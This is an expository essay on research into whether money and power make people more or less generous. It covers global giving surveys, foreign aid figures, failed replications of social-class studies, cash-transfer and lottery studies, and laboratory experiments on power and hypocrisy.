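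A study that counted only gifts to registered charities, leaving out religious and direct gifts, would miss most of the giving in many poor countries. In Africa, 55 percent of people gave directly to someone in need, 40 percent gave for religious reasons and 24 percent gave to a charity. In Europe, 41 percent gave to a charity and 26 percent gave directly. Charities received 77 percent of the value of donations in Hong Kong and 6 percent in Sierra Leone.

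National income isn't the only influence on giving. People in Japan gave 0.16 percent of their income, about an eighteenth of the Nigerian share, but people in Qatar, which is also rich, gave more than people in most poor countries. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026), which covers the following year's survey, reports that people gave nearly three times as much in countries where over 80 percent felt they belonged to their local community as in countries where belonging was low. If economic growth draws people to cities where they don't know their neighbours, it could weaken this motive for giving while leaving them with more to spend.

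People in poorer countries don't seem to support fewer causes. The 2025 report lists the five most popular causes on each continent and the percentage of people who support each one. These percentages add up to an average of about 1.7 top-five causes per respondent in Africa and about 1.3 in Europe. Europeans may support more of the less popular causes, which the lists leave out. Still, if wealth greatly increased the number of causes people support, the African figure should not be higher.

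There is more evidence of a difference in whom people help. Animal welfare is among the five most popular causes only in Europe and Oceania. In the 2026 survey, donors in higher-income countries gave a larger share to charities that work in many countries. Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026) reports that Britons gave a smaller share of their income than people worldwide (0.7 percent against 1 percent), but that a larger share of their donations went to international charities (18 percent against 14 percent).

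Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that Britons gave about 0.13 percent of their income to international charities, and people worldwide about 0.14 percent. This suggests that people in a rich country can give a smaller share of their income overall than people worldwide, but about the same share to international charities.

### What governments spend at home

Low private giving in rich countries may also be due to the help that taxes already fund. The economic historian Peter Lindert traced public social spending, which includes pensions, health care and support for the poor and unemployed, back to the eighteenth century. Around 1900, governments in today's rich countries typically spent less than 1 percent of national income on cash benefits and similar help. Rich democracies now spend about a fifth of national income on social programmes, while most poor countries spend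 a much smaller share.

That increase is far larger than any change in charitable giving. A Swede who gives little to beggars may pay, through taxes, for the hospital care of many more strangers than a Nigerian who gives to a beggar every day helps. Government spending also reaches people whom private donors tend to overlook, such as those with unpopular illnesses.

But social spending is a poor measure of how far taxpayers' concern extends. Most taxpayers expect to grow old and fall ill, so much of the spending is insurance for themselves and their parents. Lindert attributes much of the growth in social spending to ageing populations and to the spread of the vote, which gave poorer people a say over the budget. If he is right, governments began to serve more people's interests because those people had gained power, and the values of the rich need not have changed.

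Some of the spending still goes to people who can neither vote nor repay it, such as severely disabled children. A wealthy society that looks after them devotes resources to more people's interests than one that leaves them to their families, though nearly all of these recipients live within its borders.

### What governments spend abroad

Foreign aid is a better test of concern for outsiders, because its recipients have no vote in the country that pays. The main measure is official development assistance, government spending meant to promote development and welfare in poorer countries. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that its main group of donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025. That was 0.26 percent of their combined national income, and they spent roughly 80 times as much on social programmes at home.

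Foreign aid fell by 23.1 percent after inflation in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, even though the donors had not become poorer. Their combined national income was about $63 trillion in 2024 and $67 trillion in 2025, calculated by dividing each year's aid by its share of national income. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, and the five largest donors accounted for almost 96 percent of the total decline. The OECD projects another fall of 5.8 percent in 2026.

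The countries that give the largest shares of national income are all rich: Norway (1.03 percent), Luxembourg (0.99), Sweden (0.85) and Denmark (0.72). They were the only members of the group to reach the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. The United States is richer per person than Sweden but gave only about 0.1 percent. Rich countries can afford generous aid, but wealth doesn't determine whether they give it or keep giving it after an election.

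Not all official aid reflects concern for the world's poor. The figures include the cost of housing refugees within the donor country. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including spending by European Union institutions. This was the most any country has ever received in a year, and more than the donors' direct aid to all the least developed countries combined. European governments may care about Ukrainians for their own sake, but they also have a strong interest in stopping Russia.

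The American cuts are also a rough test of whether private donors step in when a government withdraws. US aid fell by about $38 billion in 2025 prices, while private gifts to American charities for international affairs rose by about $1.3 billion, to $33 billion. Purely altruistic donors who cared about the same projects should have replaced much more of the lost money, though some would have needed more than a year to respond, and few could have known which clinics had lost funding. Even so, these private gifts exceeded the US government's $29 billion in official aid that year.

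## Comparisons of richer and poorer people, and studies of sudden money

People also help others in many ways that donations and taxes don't measure, such as forwarding a stranger's letter, stopping for a pedestrian or telling a job applicant the truth. Psychologists use the term "prosocial behaviour" for actions that benefit others and require some sacrifice. Since 2010 they have argued about whether people of higher social class do more or less of it.

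Studies of social class are only indirect evidence about money, because class usually means a mixture of income, education and occupation, or the place people give themselves on a ladder that represents society. A plumber, for example, can earn more than a lecturer and still rank lower on education and occupational prestige.

### The case against the upper class

Paul Piff, Michael Kraus and colleagues began the dispute with *Having less, giving more* (2010), which reports four studies of roughly 80 to 155 people each. In one, participants played a dictator game, in which one person divides points with a stranger who has no say. Lower-class participants gave more. They also favoured giving a larger share of one's salary to charity, entrusted more points to a partner, and were more willing to help a lab mate who had turned up late. The researchers argued that people with few resources have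 to rely on others and so pay more attention to them. Magee and Smith's theory of power similarly holds that independence creates social distance.

Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, went further with seven studies of rule-breaking, lying and cheating.

| Participants | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 274 drivers at a four-way stop | Whether they waited their turn | 12.4% cut in, more often in higher-status cars |
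| 152 drivers at a pedestrian crossing | Whether they stopped for someone waiting | 34.9% didn't, more often in higher-status cars |
| 105 students | How likely they were to do eight unethical things | Higher-ranked students said they were more likely |
| 129 students made to feel high or low in rank | How many sweets they took from a jar meant for children | 1.17 in the high-rank group, 0.60 in the low-rank group |
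| 108 people online | The chance they would tell a job candidate that the job was about to end | About 4.6 points lower for each step up a ten-step ladder |
| 195 people online | Whether they overstated a dice score that was always 12 | 31 did, and higher-ranked people overstated more |
| 90 people online | How likely they were to steal, take bribes or overcharge at work | Higher-ranked people said they were more likely |

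Attitudes to greed seemed to explain part of the difference. In the last study, the researchers asked half the participants to first list three benefits of greed. Among those participants, lower-ranked people were as willing to behave badly as higher-ranked people.

Only the study with the sweets tested whether rank causes bad behaviour, and it changed how students felt about their rank for a few minutes, but not what they owned. In the pedestrian crossing study, the researchers classed only five cars in the lowest of their five status groups and 13 in the highest, so a few drivers could have changed the result.

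The consistency of the findings was also suspicious, because small studies often miss real effects. If each of seven studies has a 57 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all seven will detect it only about 2 percent of the time. The psychologist Gregory Francis calculated a 2 percent probability that every study in this set would find the effect, and concluded that the published results were probably a biased selection.

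### Replications and larger samples

Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the results. In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung, Vosgerau and colleagues (2023) repeated both driving studies with larger samples and plans registered in advance, and found no evidence that drivers of higher-status cars behaved worse. According to the entry *Having less, giving more* in FORRT's atlas of replications, Stamos and colleagues found no support for the 2010 results in two studies, one of which closely copied the dictator game with Californian students. Another entry, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, describes four repetitions of the greed experiment. When the researchers combined them with the original, praising greed no longer changed the relationship between class and bad behaviour.

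In the largest test, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) surveyed 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India and tested 35 published claims about class. About half of the claims replicated, but none of the three about behaviour did. In the hiring task, people who placed themselves higher on the ladder were slightly less likely to deceive the candidate in the United States, France and India, which is the opposite of the original finding. There was no clear difference in Switzerland.

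Some of the unflattering claims did hold up. Higher-class people scored higher on narcissism in three of the four countries. They also scored higher in three countries on entitlement, the belief that one deserves more than others. The correlations were modest, at most 0.27. So people can believe they deserve more than others without treating them any worse.

Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, had already challenged the claims about generosity with large surveys designed to represent whole populations. In eight studies, higher-class people were more likely to donate, volunteer and help in everyday situations. They also trusted strangers more in a game with real money and were more trustworthy when strangers trusted them.

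In their American data, whether higher-class households gave a larger share of their income depends on whether researchers count people who give nothing. Among 32,090 households, 44 percent had given to charity during the year. Near the average, households one standard deviation higher in class had roughly twice the odds of giving, equivalent to a rise from a 50 percent chance to a 67 percent chance. Among donors alone, households one standard deviation higher in class gave about 0.23 percentage points less of their income, but across all households they gave about 0.08 points more. The psychologists who called the rich less charitable had relied partly on figures for donors alone.

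These comparisons may overstate the relative generosity of richer people in another way. Korndörfer and colleagues left gifts to religious organisations out of their main American analysis because much of that money pays for the congregation itself. But poorer Americans give a larger share of their donations to religion than richer ones do, so leaving those gifts out removes more of poorer people's giving.

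### Does inequality make the rich less generous?

The results may conflict because wealth makes people selfish only in some places. *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* notes that most of the studies in which upper-class people behaved worse than others came from the United States, while European studies tended to find the reverse. In German dictator games, for example, pupils at more selective schools gave more than other pupils, and doctors gave more than nurses.

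In *High Economic Inequality Leads Higher Income Individuals to be Less Generous*, Côté, House and Willer (2015) proposed that large gaps between rich and poor make the rich feel entitled. They used a survey in which 1,498 Americans could give away something of real value. People with higher incomes gave less than people with lower incomes in the most unequal states, but more in the least unequal states.

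Pacific Standard's *Economic Inequality Dampens the Generosity of the Wealthy* describes their follow-up experiment. Each of 704 people saw a chart that made inequality in their home state look either high or low, then decided how many of ten raffle tickets to give to someone who had none. Richer participants were less generous than poorer ones only when the chart showed high inequality.

The idea has not held up well. Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff (2019), in *No evidence that economic inequality moderates the effect of income on generosity*, looked for the pattern in much larger American, German and international data sets and did not find it. A 2024 replication of the experiment also failed, according to FORRT's entry on the original paper. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* reports the opposite pattern across American postal districts.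 The richest income group outgave the poorest by a wider margin where local inequality was greater.

Whillans (2019), in *Income Inequality Affects Donations Only for High-Income People Who Feel Financially Insecure*, analyzed data on about a million people in 140 countries. In more unequal countries, people with high incomes were less likely than poorer people to donate money but more likely to volunteer. Those who felt financially insecure or distrusted others were especially unlikely to donate. This fits Inglehart's view that security matters separately from income, although people who feel insecure may differ in other ways too.

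### How large the difference is

In *Social class and prosociality*, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies. They found that higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of .065. The result was about the same whether studies measured class by income, education and occupation or by people's own sense of their rank. It did not vary significantly with inequality or any other feature of the societies they tested.

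A correlation of .065 is very small, and means that class accounts for about 0.4 percent of the variation in prosocial behaviour. If both traits follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one of higher class will be the more prosocial about 52 times in 100. Knowing that a neighbour is rich is almost no use in predicting whether they will help. The average is still useful evidence against the claim that wealth generally makes people selfish.

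Using a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, Paul Vanags and colleagues (2025) similarly reported in *PNAS Nexus* that richer people tended to be more prosocial than poorer people in the same country. This is consistent with the Charities Aid Foundation's finding that people in rich countries give a smaller share of their income, because that finding compares countries rather than people within a country.

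Wu and colleagues also found that the correlation was .079 for acts that take money, time or effort, but .039 for good intentions. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025), a summary of the work, suggests that rich and poor people have about equally generous goals, and that the rich are better able to carry them out. If so, wealth helps people act on values they already hold. However, people can claim good intentions without giving anything up, which could hide a real difference in how much rich and poor people care.

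The correlation was .065 when others could see what people did and .016 when they couldn't. Higher-class people may care more about the reputation they gain from visible good deeds. But Wu and colleagues caution that only a few studies compared the two settings. In an experiment, Batruch and colleagues let people give away raffle tickets publicly or privately. They found no sign that class mattered more in one setting than the other, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small difference.

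### Help with and without contact

The average may also hide two opposing effects. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026), argue that working-class people grow up relying on others and so feel more obliged to help someone in front of them, but have less money to help with. They reanalysed the 245 studies in Wu and colleagues' data that measured actual behaviour and objective class, covering 679,721 people. They sorted the results by whether the helper dealt directly with the person who benefited and whether helping cost money.

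| Correlation between class and helping | Helping costs money | Helping doesn't cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | .02 | .02 |
| No direct contact | .12 | .08 |

Higher-class people did more to help people they never met, for instance by donating or signing up to volunteer, particularly when helping cost money. When people met the person they were helping, class made almost no difference. Stark and colleagues' theory implies that working-class people should help more when they meet the person and helping costs no money. In those situations, higher-class people helped very slightly more (a correlation of .02), which Stark and colleagues attribute to other costs that most real situations involve, such as time.

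It is also uncertain whether culture explains the difference that contact makes. In German survey data, Stark and colleagues found that lower-class people felt less in control of their lives, and that people who felt this way spent slightly more time caring for others. But the survey's question about control measures dependence more than a feeling of connection. When Batruch and colleagues asked people how much they saw themselves as connected to others, less-educated people scored higher only in India.

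These studies suggest that class is related more to how far people's help reaches than to how kindly they treat those they deal with directly. A cleaner who looks after her neighbour's children every evening and an accountant who sends money to a refugee charity may be equally generous, but the accountant's help reaches people outside her own circle. The studies don't show that the accountant cares less about her neighbours, or that the cleaner wouldn't support refugees if she could afford to.

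### Letters, wallets and millionaires

People who know that researchers are watching may behave better than usual. For *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop therefore tested Dutch households without telling them. They delivered letters to the wrong homes, some expensive and some cheap, and waited to see who would send them on. The residents could see that each envelope contained either cash or a payment card that only the addressee could use.

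Rich households were substantially more likely to return the letters. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, rich and poor households appeared equally altruistic once the researchers allowed for the strain of poverty and for how much more a banknote is worth to someone short of money. The residents were at home and nobody they knew was watching, so the rich households' behaviour is hard to attribute to a wish for a good reputation.

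Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy gave €100 to Dutch bank customers who had at least €1 million and let them share it with someone on a low income (*Giving behavior of millionaires*, 2015). The millionaires gave away about €70 on average, whereas participants in typical dictator games give less than 30 percent of the money. The millionaires gave somewhat less in a version where the other person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They seem to have treated the first version as a chance to help and the second as a negotiation.

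€100 is a ten-thousandth of a €1 million fortune, so keeping it would have made little difference to the millionaires. They had also agreed to take part in research, which stingy or busy millionaires may have declined to do. The experiment shows that these people were willing to give up a trivial sum to help the poor. It is little evidence of whether they would give up a tenth of their fortune, which most of the 400 richest Americans have not done.

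In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues compared countries instead of households. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and contained the supposed owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the time if the wallet held no money and 51 percent if it held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tested wallets containing about $94, the rate was even higher.

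Employees in richer countries were generally more likely to write. About three quarters did so in Switzerland, but fewer than a quarter in China. Most of the employees were not rich, so the difference reflects conditions in a country more than personal wealth. The use of email may also explain part of it. When Chinese researchers repeated the study, most employees who had not written had still kept the wallet safe for its owner.

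### Lottery winners

These comparisons don't establish whether money caused people's behaviour. Studies of lottery winners can better isolate its effect. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green surveyed 342 American winners for *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (2006) and compared people who had won different amounts. Those with larger prizes were more hostile to inheritance taxes and somewhat less keen on government redistribution, but their broader views about inequality and the role of the state were much the same as those of people who had won less.

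In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014), Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British lottery winners before and after their wins. Winners became more likely to support the Conservative Party, and the shift was larger among those who won more. They also became more likely to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth.

Both results suggest that money shifts winners' political views towards their own financial interests, but this is only a limited narrowing of their values. A winner who votes against inheritance tax may want to leave everything to her daughter, or may prefer to choose charities herself rather than let a government choose for her. Views on tax also aren't a measure of how much winners give away.

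A Dutch lottery awards prizes to whole postcodes, which allows researchers to test for status spending. Peter Kuhn, Peter Kooreman and colleagues (2011) found that people who lived next to winners but had not won themselves were more likely than others to buy a new car, as Hopkins and Kornienko's model of status would predict. One household's windfall can therefore lead its neighbours to put more of their own money into consumption.

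### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash, which recipients may spend however they like. From 2020 it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 such people received $50 a month as a comparison group. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so later differences between the groups should come from the money and not from the recipients' character.

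Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group. The largest increases were for food (about $67), rent ($52) and transport ($50). Financial help to others, such as relatives and friends, rose by about $22 a month, or 26 percent. This fits the theory that people meet urgent wants first and then spend more on other goals. But the extra help came to only about 2 cents of each extra dollar they received, and most of it went to people they knew.

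David Broockman, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that the money had minimal effects on whether recipients took part in politics and on most of their political attitudes, including their views on redistribution. Self-interest could explain why the lottery winners changed their minds and these recipients mostly didn't, since the recipients, who had low incomes, still had little reason to fear higher taxes on the wealthy.

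### Ten thousand dollars at once

Ryan Dwyer, William Brady and colleagues found far more generosity in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023). Two wealthy donors had given $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, who had to spend it within three months. The recipients spent an average of more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 given to charity. The other $4,700 or so went to other people, many of them family and friends.

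The researchers asked half the participants to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups spent similar amounts on others, although the researchers had expected the first group to be more generous. Concern for reputation therefore doesn't seem to explain why participants spent money on others, although both groups knew the researchers would see what they bought.

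These people spent 64 cents of each dollar on others, and the American recipients only 2, partly because the researchers counted different things. The 64 cents includes purchases that also benefit the buyer, such as a family holiday or a new refrigerator, whereas the $22 covers only financial help. The participants had also applied through Twitter for an unusual experiment, and had to spend the money quickly rather than save it. Many may have felt they should pass on a gift from a stranger. The American payments arrived every month, like wages, and went to people who often had rent to catch up on.

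Recipients gave about 17 percent of the $10,000 to charity alone, many times the share of their income that people usually give. How someone spends a sudden gift may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do with a permanent raise.

### What money changes

In the cash experiments, extra money caused people to give more to others, usually starting with those close to them. The studies found no sign that it makes people treat others worse. But most of the increase in giving could come from values the recipients already held. Higher-class people also tend to help those they never meet, which could come from their education, work or upbringing as much as from their money. A monthly payment to an adult doesn't change the first three very much.

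The follow-ups are also too short to show whether money eventually changes what people care about. Dwyer and colleagues tracked spending for months, and the American trial lasted three years. If Inglehart is right that people form their basic values before adulthood, the effect of greater security might appear only in the recipients' children. The American recipients also knew that the payments would end, so they had a reason to avoid lasting commitments such as paying a cousin's university fees.

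The cash also didn't make anyone rich. A total of $36,000 over three years can get a household out of debt, but it doesn't free anyone from needing a job, a landlord's patience or help from relatives. If wealth changes people mainly by ending their dependence on others, these trials would not have detected that effect. Large lottery prizes can end that dependence, but the studies of winners described here measured political opinions and car purchases, not whose interests the winners later served.

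## Laboratory experiments on power

The cash trials gave people money but hardly any power over others. Psychologists have studied power separately, usually by giving students a little of it for a few minutes. They have mainly tested two hypotheses. The corrupting hypothesis is that power makes people more selfish, whatever they were like before. The revealing hypothesis is that power lets people act on their existing dispositions, so kind people give more and selfish people take more.

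Suppose Anna would normally share €5 out of €10 with a stranger, and Ben would share €3. If power corrupts, each might share €1 less, so that Anna shares €4 and Ben €2. If power reveals character, Anna might share €6 and Ben nothing. The average falls from €4 to €3 either way, so an experiment that reports only averages can't distinguish between the hypotheses. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure what each person is like before giving them power.

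If power reveals the values a leader brought to the job, a society can do a lot to get leaders with broad values by choosing them well. But if power corrupts, even a well-chosen leader will come to serve fewer people's interests.

### How to make someone powerful

In a role experiment, researchers randomly assign people to play a boss or a subordinate. The boss may give orders, judge the others' work or divide a reward. But those playing the boss may behave as they think a boss is supposed to. In Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment at Stanford University, students playing guards made students playing prisoners do push-ups and sleep on concrete. The experiment was planned for two weeks but ended after six days. Some of the guards' cruelty may have been an act they thought the role called for.

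Other researchers let participants decide how much money they and others take home. This power is real, though small, and participants have to pretend less when they use it. But a leader with more power usually also has more to gain by being selfish, which makes it hard to separate the effect of power from the effect of temptation.

One of the most common methods is recall, in which participants write about a time they had power over someone, or someone had power over them. It is cheap and works online, but it can only show the effects of feeling powerful, because participants don't gain control over anything. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues point out in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) that both recall and role-play may also let participants guess what the experimenters expect to find.

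### Managers with and without powers

In 1972, David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in a simulated company. Half had formal powers, such as giving raises, cutting pay and transferring workers, while the other half could only use persuasion. As MacLellan (2013) recounts in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, managers with formal powers relied on persuasion in only 16 percent of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They also gave their workers lower ratings and were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to outside incentives such as pay. Only 35 percent of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 percent of the other managers.

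Managers who can offer a raise will often do so, and the others had none to offer, so using the powers isn't in itself a sign of corruption. The low ratings and lack of interest in meeting the workers are better evidence, because they suggest that the managers had come to think less of the people they controlled. Magee and Smith's theory of social distance predicts a similar change.

MacLellan repeated Kipnis's experiment with seven students, who supervised imaginary workers by email. He reports that they used their powers in only two of 28 attempts, and suggests that managers now find the open use of power less acceptable. But he counted only threats. Giving raises was also one of the powers in Kipnis's study, and all four students with formal powers offered their workers a $2 raise, so by Kipnis's definition all four used power. Seven people are also far too few to show whether managers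 have changed since 1972.

### Rewards within reach

In 2003, Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach theory of power to explain such findings. They argued that powerful people pay more attention to potential rewards and so pursue their own interests more readily. They also reported that powerful people were more likely to take extra cookies from a shared plate, eat with their mouths open and scatter crumbs.

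The theory doesn't strictly imply that power makes people selfish, since someone who finds helping others rewarding might help more once in power. Giurge and colleagues cite an experiment in which power made people more willing to lie for their own benefit but less willing to lie for someone else's. Power seems to have made them care more about who gained from a lie, rather than simply removing their scruples about lying.

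### Leaders who set their own pay

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested the hypothesis that power corrupts, using real money. They gave leaders either one follower or three, and either three or four ways to divide a payment. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to take money at their followers' expense.

Giurge and colleagues used the same payments, but in euros instead of Swiss francs. Their final sample included 149 student leaders. The table shows what each option paid and how many leaders chose it.

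| Option | Leader | One follower | Each of three followers | Chosen by leaders with three options | Chosen by leaders with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | €11.00 | €9.50 | €9.50 | 32% | 16% |
| Generous | €10.50 | €10.50 | €10.50 | 43% | 33% |
| Selfish | €13.50 | €6.50 | €8.50 | 25% | 29% |
| Very selfish | €18.50 | €0.50 | €6.50 | not available | 22% |

Adding the very selfish option doubled the share of leaders who took money from their followers, from 25 to 51 percent. Unlike in Bendahan's study, the number of followers made little difference. Among leaders with one follower, 39 percent chose a selfish option, compared with 36 percent of those with three.

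The experiment shows that people with more discretion do more harm on average, which matters to their followers whatever the reason. It doesn't show that power changed anyone's values. A leader whose values stay the same may refuse to take €3 from a follower to gain €2.50 but give in when the gain is €7.50.

The researchers tested the leaders' moral reasoning after telling them about their role and before asking for their decision. The leaders read three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Their score was the percentage of those considerations that appealed to moral principles rather than self-interest, approval or existing rules. The average score was 39%. Leaders with three followers scored about 7 percentage points lower than leaders with one.

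But having more followers lowered leaders' reasoning scores without making them more selfish. Leaders with more options did act more selfishly, though their scores didn't fall. Giurge and colleagues found some evidence that having more followers increased selfishness indirectly, by worsening leaders' reasoning, but this link disappeared in several alternative analyses. Their measure of selfishness also ranked the generous option as more selfish than the default, so the raw counts are easier to interpret.

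Having power over someone can also make people feel responsible for them. In another experiment that Giurge and colleagues cite, greater power made people keep more money for themselves, but the effect was weaker when the other person was completely powerless. This fits poorly with the view that people serve others mainly because they depend on them. If dependence were the whole explanation, people should have treated the powerless worst.

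### Hypocrisy

In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) argue that power widens the gap between the values people profess and those they act on. Hypocrisy here means holding others to stricter standards than one follows oneself.

In the first experiment, 61 Dutch students wrote about an experience of either power or powerlessness. Half of them then judged whether it was acceptable to exaggerate travel expenses. The others rolled dice in private and reported the result, which decided how many lottery tickets they received. Of the students who rolled dice, those who had recalled power claimed more tickets. Of those who judged expenses, the ones who had recalled power were harsher, though that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

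In three more experiments, a total of 172 students answered questions about speeding when late, leaving extra wages off a tax return and keeping an abandoned stolen bicycle. Some students said how acceptable it would be for them to do this, and others said how acceptable it would be for other people. Students in the high-power groups were more lenient with themselves than with others. Those in the low-power groups were not, and in two of the experiments they were stricter with themselves.

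In the last experiment, 105 students recalled a time when they had or lacked power and thought this was either deserved or undeserved. Those who recalled deserved power were again hypocritical, but those who recalled undeserved power were stricter with themselves than with others. If this is right, power corrupts people mainly when they feel entitled to it.

No student in the last four experiments judged both themselves and others, so the results compare group averages and don't show that any particular student was a hypocrite. The experiments also had no neutral group, so they can't show whether power caused the hypocrisy or powerlessness prevented it.

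Another reason for caution is that one of the paper's three authors, Diederik Stapel, committed research fraud. In 2011, three young researchers he supervised reported irregularities in his data. Three committees then established fraud in 55 of his publications, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012).

Joris Lammers, the lead author, says the inquiry cleared all his research on power, including this paper. In a statement quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, he says he collected the data himself or with co-authors other than Stapel. He adds that Stapel had misled him on one paper, about racism in legal decisions. His account of the verdict on the hypocrisy paper does not come from the committees themselves, but it is consistent with their interim report of 2011. According to Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work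 by Social Psychologist*, that report placed Lammers's dissertation above suspicion and concluded that Stapel had acted alone. Results from small samples can still be wrong, however, even when the data are genuine.

### Entitlement

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) tested the role of entitlement more directly in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*. They told some of the 206 participants that they would be the boss of a group task and could direct the others, evaluate them and divide the money. They told the rest that everyone would have equal control. This comparison is better than one with powerless people because it shows what changes when someone gains power over equals.

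Among people with high testosterone, the future bosses scored higher on a scale of entitlement and exploitation. They were also more willing to agree, for example, that there is nothing wrong with occasionally taking credit for a subordinate's idea. Neither effect appeared among people with low testosterone. For entitlement, however, the difference in effect between the high- and low-testosterone groups was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that testosterone matters.

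If testosterone does matter, the result fits neither hypothesis neatly, since power would change only some people. Bendahan and colleagues also found that leaders with high testosterone were more likely to enrich themselves at others' expense. But Mead's participants only answered questionnaires while they waited for a task that never began, and feeling entitled doesn't always lead to treating people badly, as Batruch and colleagues' surveys of social class showed.

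### What people bring to power

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) provided the classic evidence for the revealing hypothesis. They measured whether students had a communal orientation (responding to other people's needs) or an exchange orientation (expecting something in return). Students then divided tasks between themselves and an absent participant. When they had power, exchange-oriented students gave the other person more of the work, while communal students took on more themselves.

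Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern for moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people who felt more powerful behaved more selfishly if their moral identity was weak and less selfishly if it was strong. The researchers' explanation is that feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision and made the others less aware of it.

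Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders over repeated decisions and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Honest leaders at first took less from their followers, but their honesty did not protect them from being corrupted by power. Both findings may be true, because honesty and moral identity are different traits. Good dispositions may also lose their influence after a leader's early decisions, as taking more becomes routine.

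Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012) found a limit to the revealing hypothesis in *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* In one of their three experiments, participants named charities they liked and returned a week later to choose where to donate. Powerful participants were more likely than others to choose their favourites when they faced a blank screen. When they saw a list of charities, the powerful participants switched to other organisations, while those without power were not swayed (Association for Psychological Science, *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality*).

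In another experiment, participants divided valuable tokens between themselves and others. Among those with power, selfish people hoarded the tokens and cooperative people shared them. This difference disappeared after the researchers prompted each group to think in the opposite way.

Guinote and colleagues conclude that power makes people rely more on whatever comes to mind easily, whether that comes from a lasting disposition or something they have just read. This is close to Hirsh, Galinsky and Zhong's account of disinhibition. The finding also suggests that reminders could influence what powerful people do. For example, a minister who sees a list of neglected causes every morning might fund some that she would never have thought of herself.

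The charity experiment is one of the few that come close to measuring breadth of values, and its result is ambiguous. Powerful participants stuck more closely to the causes they already favoured when they had no list to choose from, but they supported causes they hadn't named when they were given one. Even then, each participant may have supported only one cause.

### Power over others and control over one's own life

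A senior job usually gives people more power over others and more control over their own lives. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018) argue in *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* that these have opposite effects. They asked 793 Polish adults how much power they had over others, how much control they had over their own lives and how verbally aggressive they were.

People with more power over others also tended to have more control over their own lives (a correlation of 0.44). Power over others had a correlation of 0.18 with aggression, while personal control had almost none (0.01). But people with a lot of personal control also tended to have a lot of power, which could hide a calming effect of control. The usual formula for separating two overlapping predictors gives, for personal control,

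(0.01 − 0.44 × 0.18) / (1 − 0.44²) ≈ −0.09

and for power over others about 0.22. So among people with equal power over others, those with more control over their own lives were slightly less aggressive.

A second study, of 445 people, found the same pattern for willingness to exploit others. A third surveyed 557 employees at different levels of their organisations. Those in higher positions had more of both kinds of control, one of which increased aggression and exploitation while the other reduced them. This could explain why some studies find that powerful people behave worse and others don't. Cislak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who generally felt powerful were no more exploitative than others, and were more generous.

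The distinction also suggests that wealth and power may have different effects. If Cislak and colleagues are right, someone whose inheritance gives her control over her own life, but no employees or subjects, should become less inclined to exploit others. But their studies are surveys, so they can't show whether the power or the aggression came first. Aggressive people may seek influence over others, or may overestimate how much they have.

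### Missing comparisons

Most experiments on power compare powerful people with powerless ones and leave out everyone in between. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 399 studies in *Low power individuals in social power research* and found that 64 percent compared high power only with low power, while 17 percent compared both with a control group. Of the 74 studies that compared just one of the two with a control group, 71 tested high power.

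Without a control group, researchers can't tell which group has changed. Suppose people normally share €4 with a stranger, powerful people also share €4, and powerless people share €5 because they are anxious to please. An experiment without a control group would find that the powerful share €1 less than the powerless. Researchers could easily conclude that power makes people selfish, although power had no effect on how much people shared. In 52.5 percent of studies without a control group, the researchers attributed the difference to high power.

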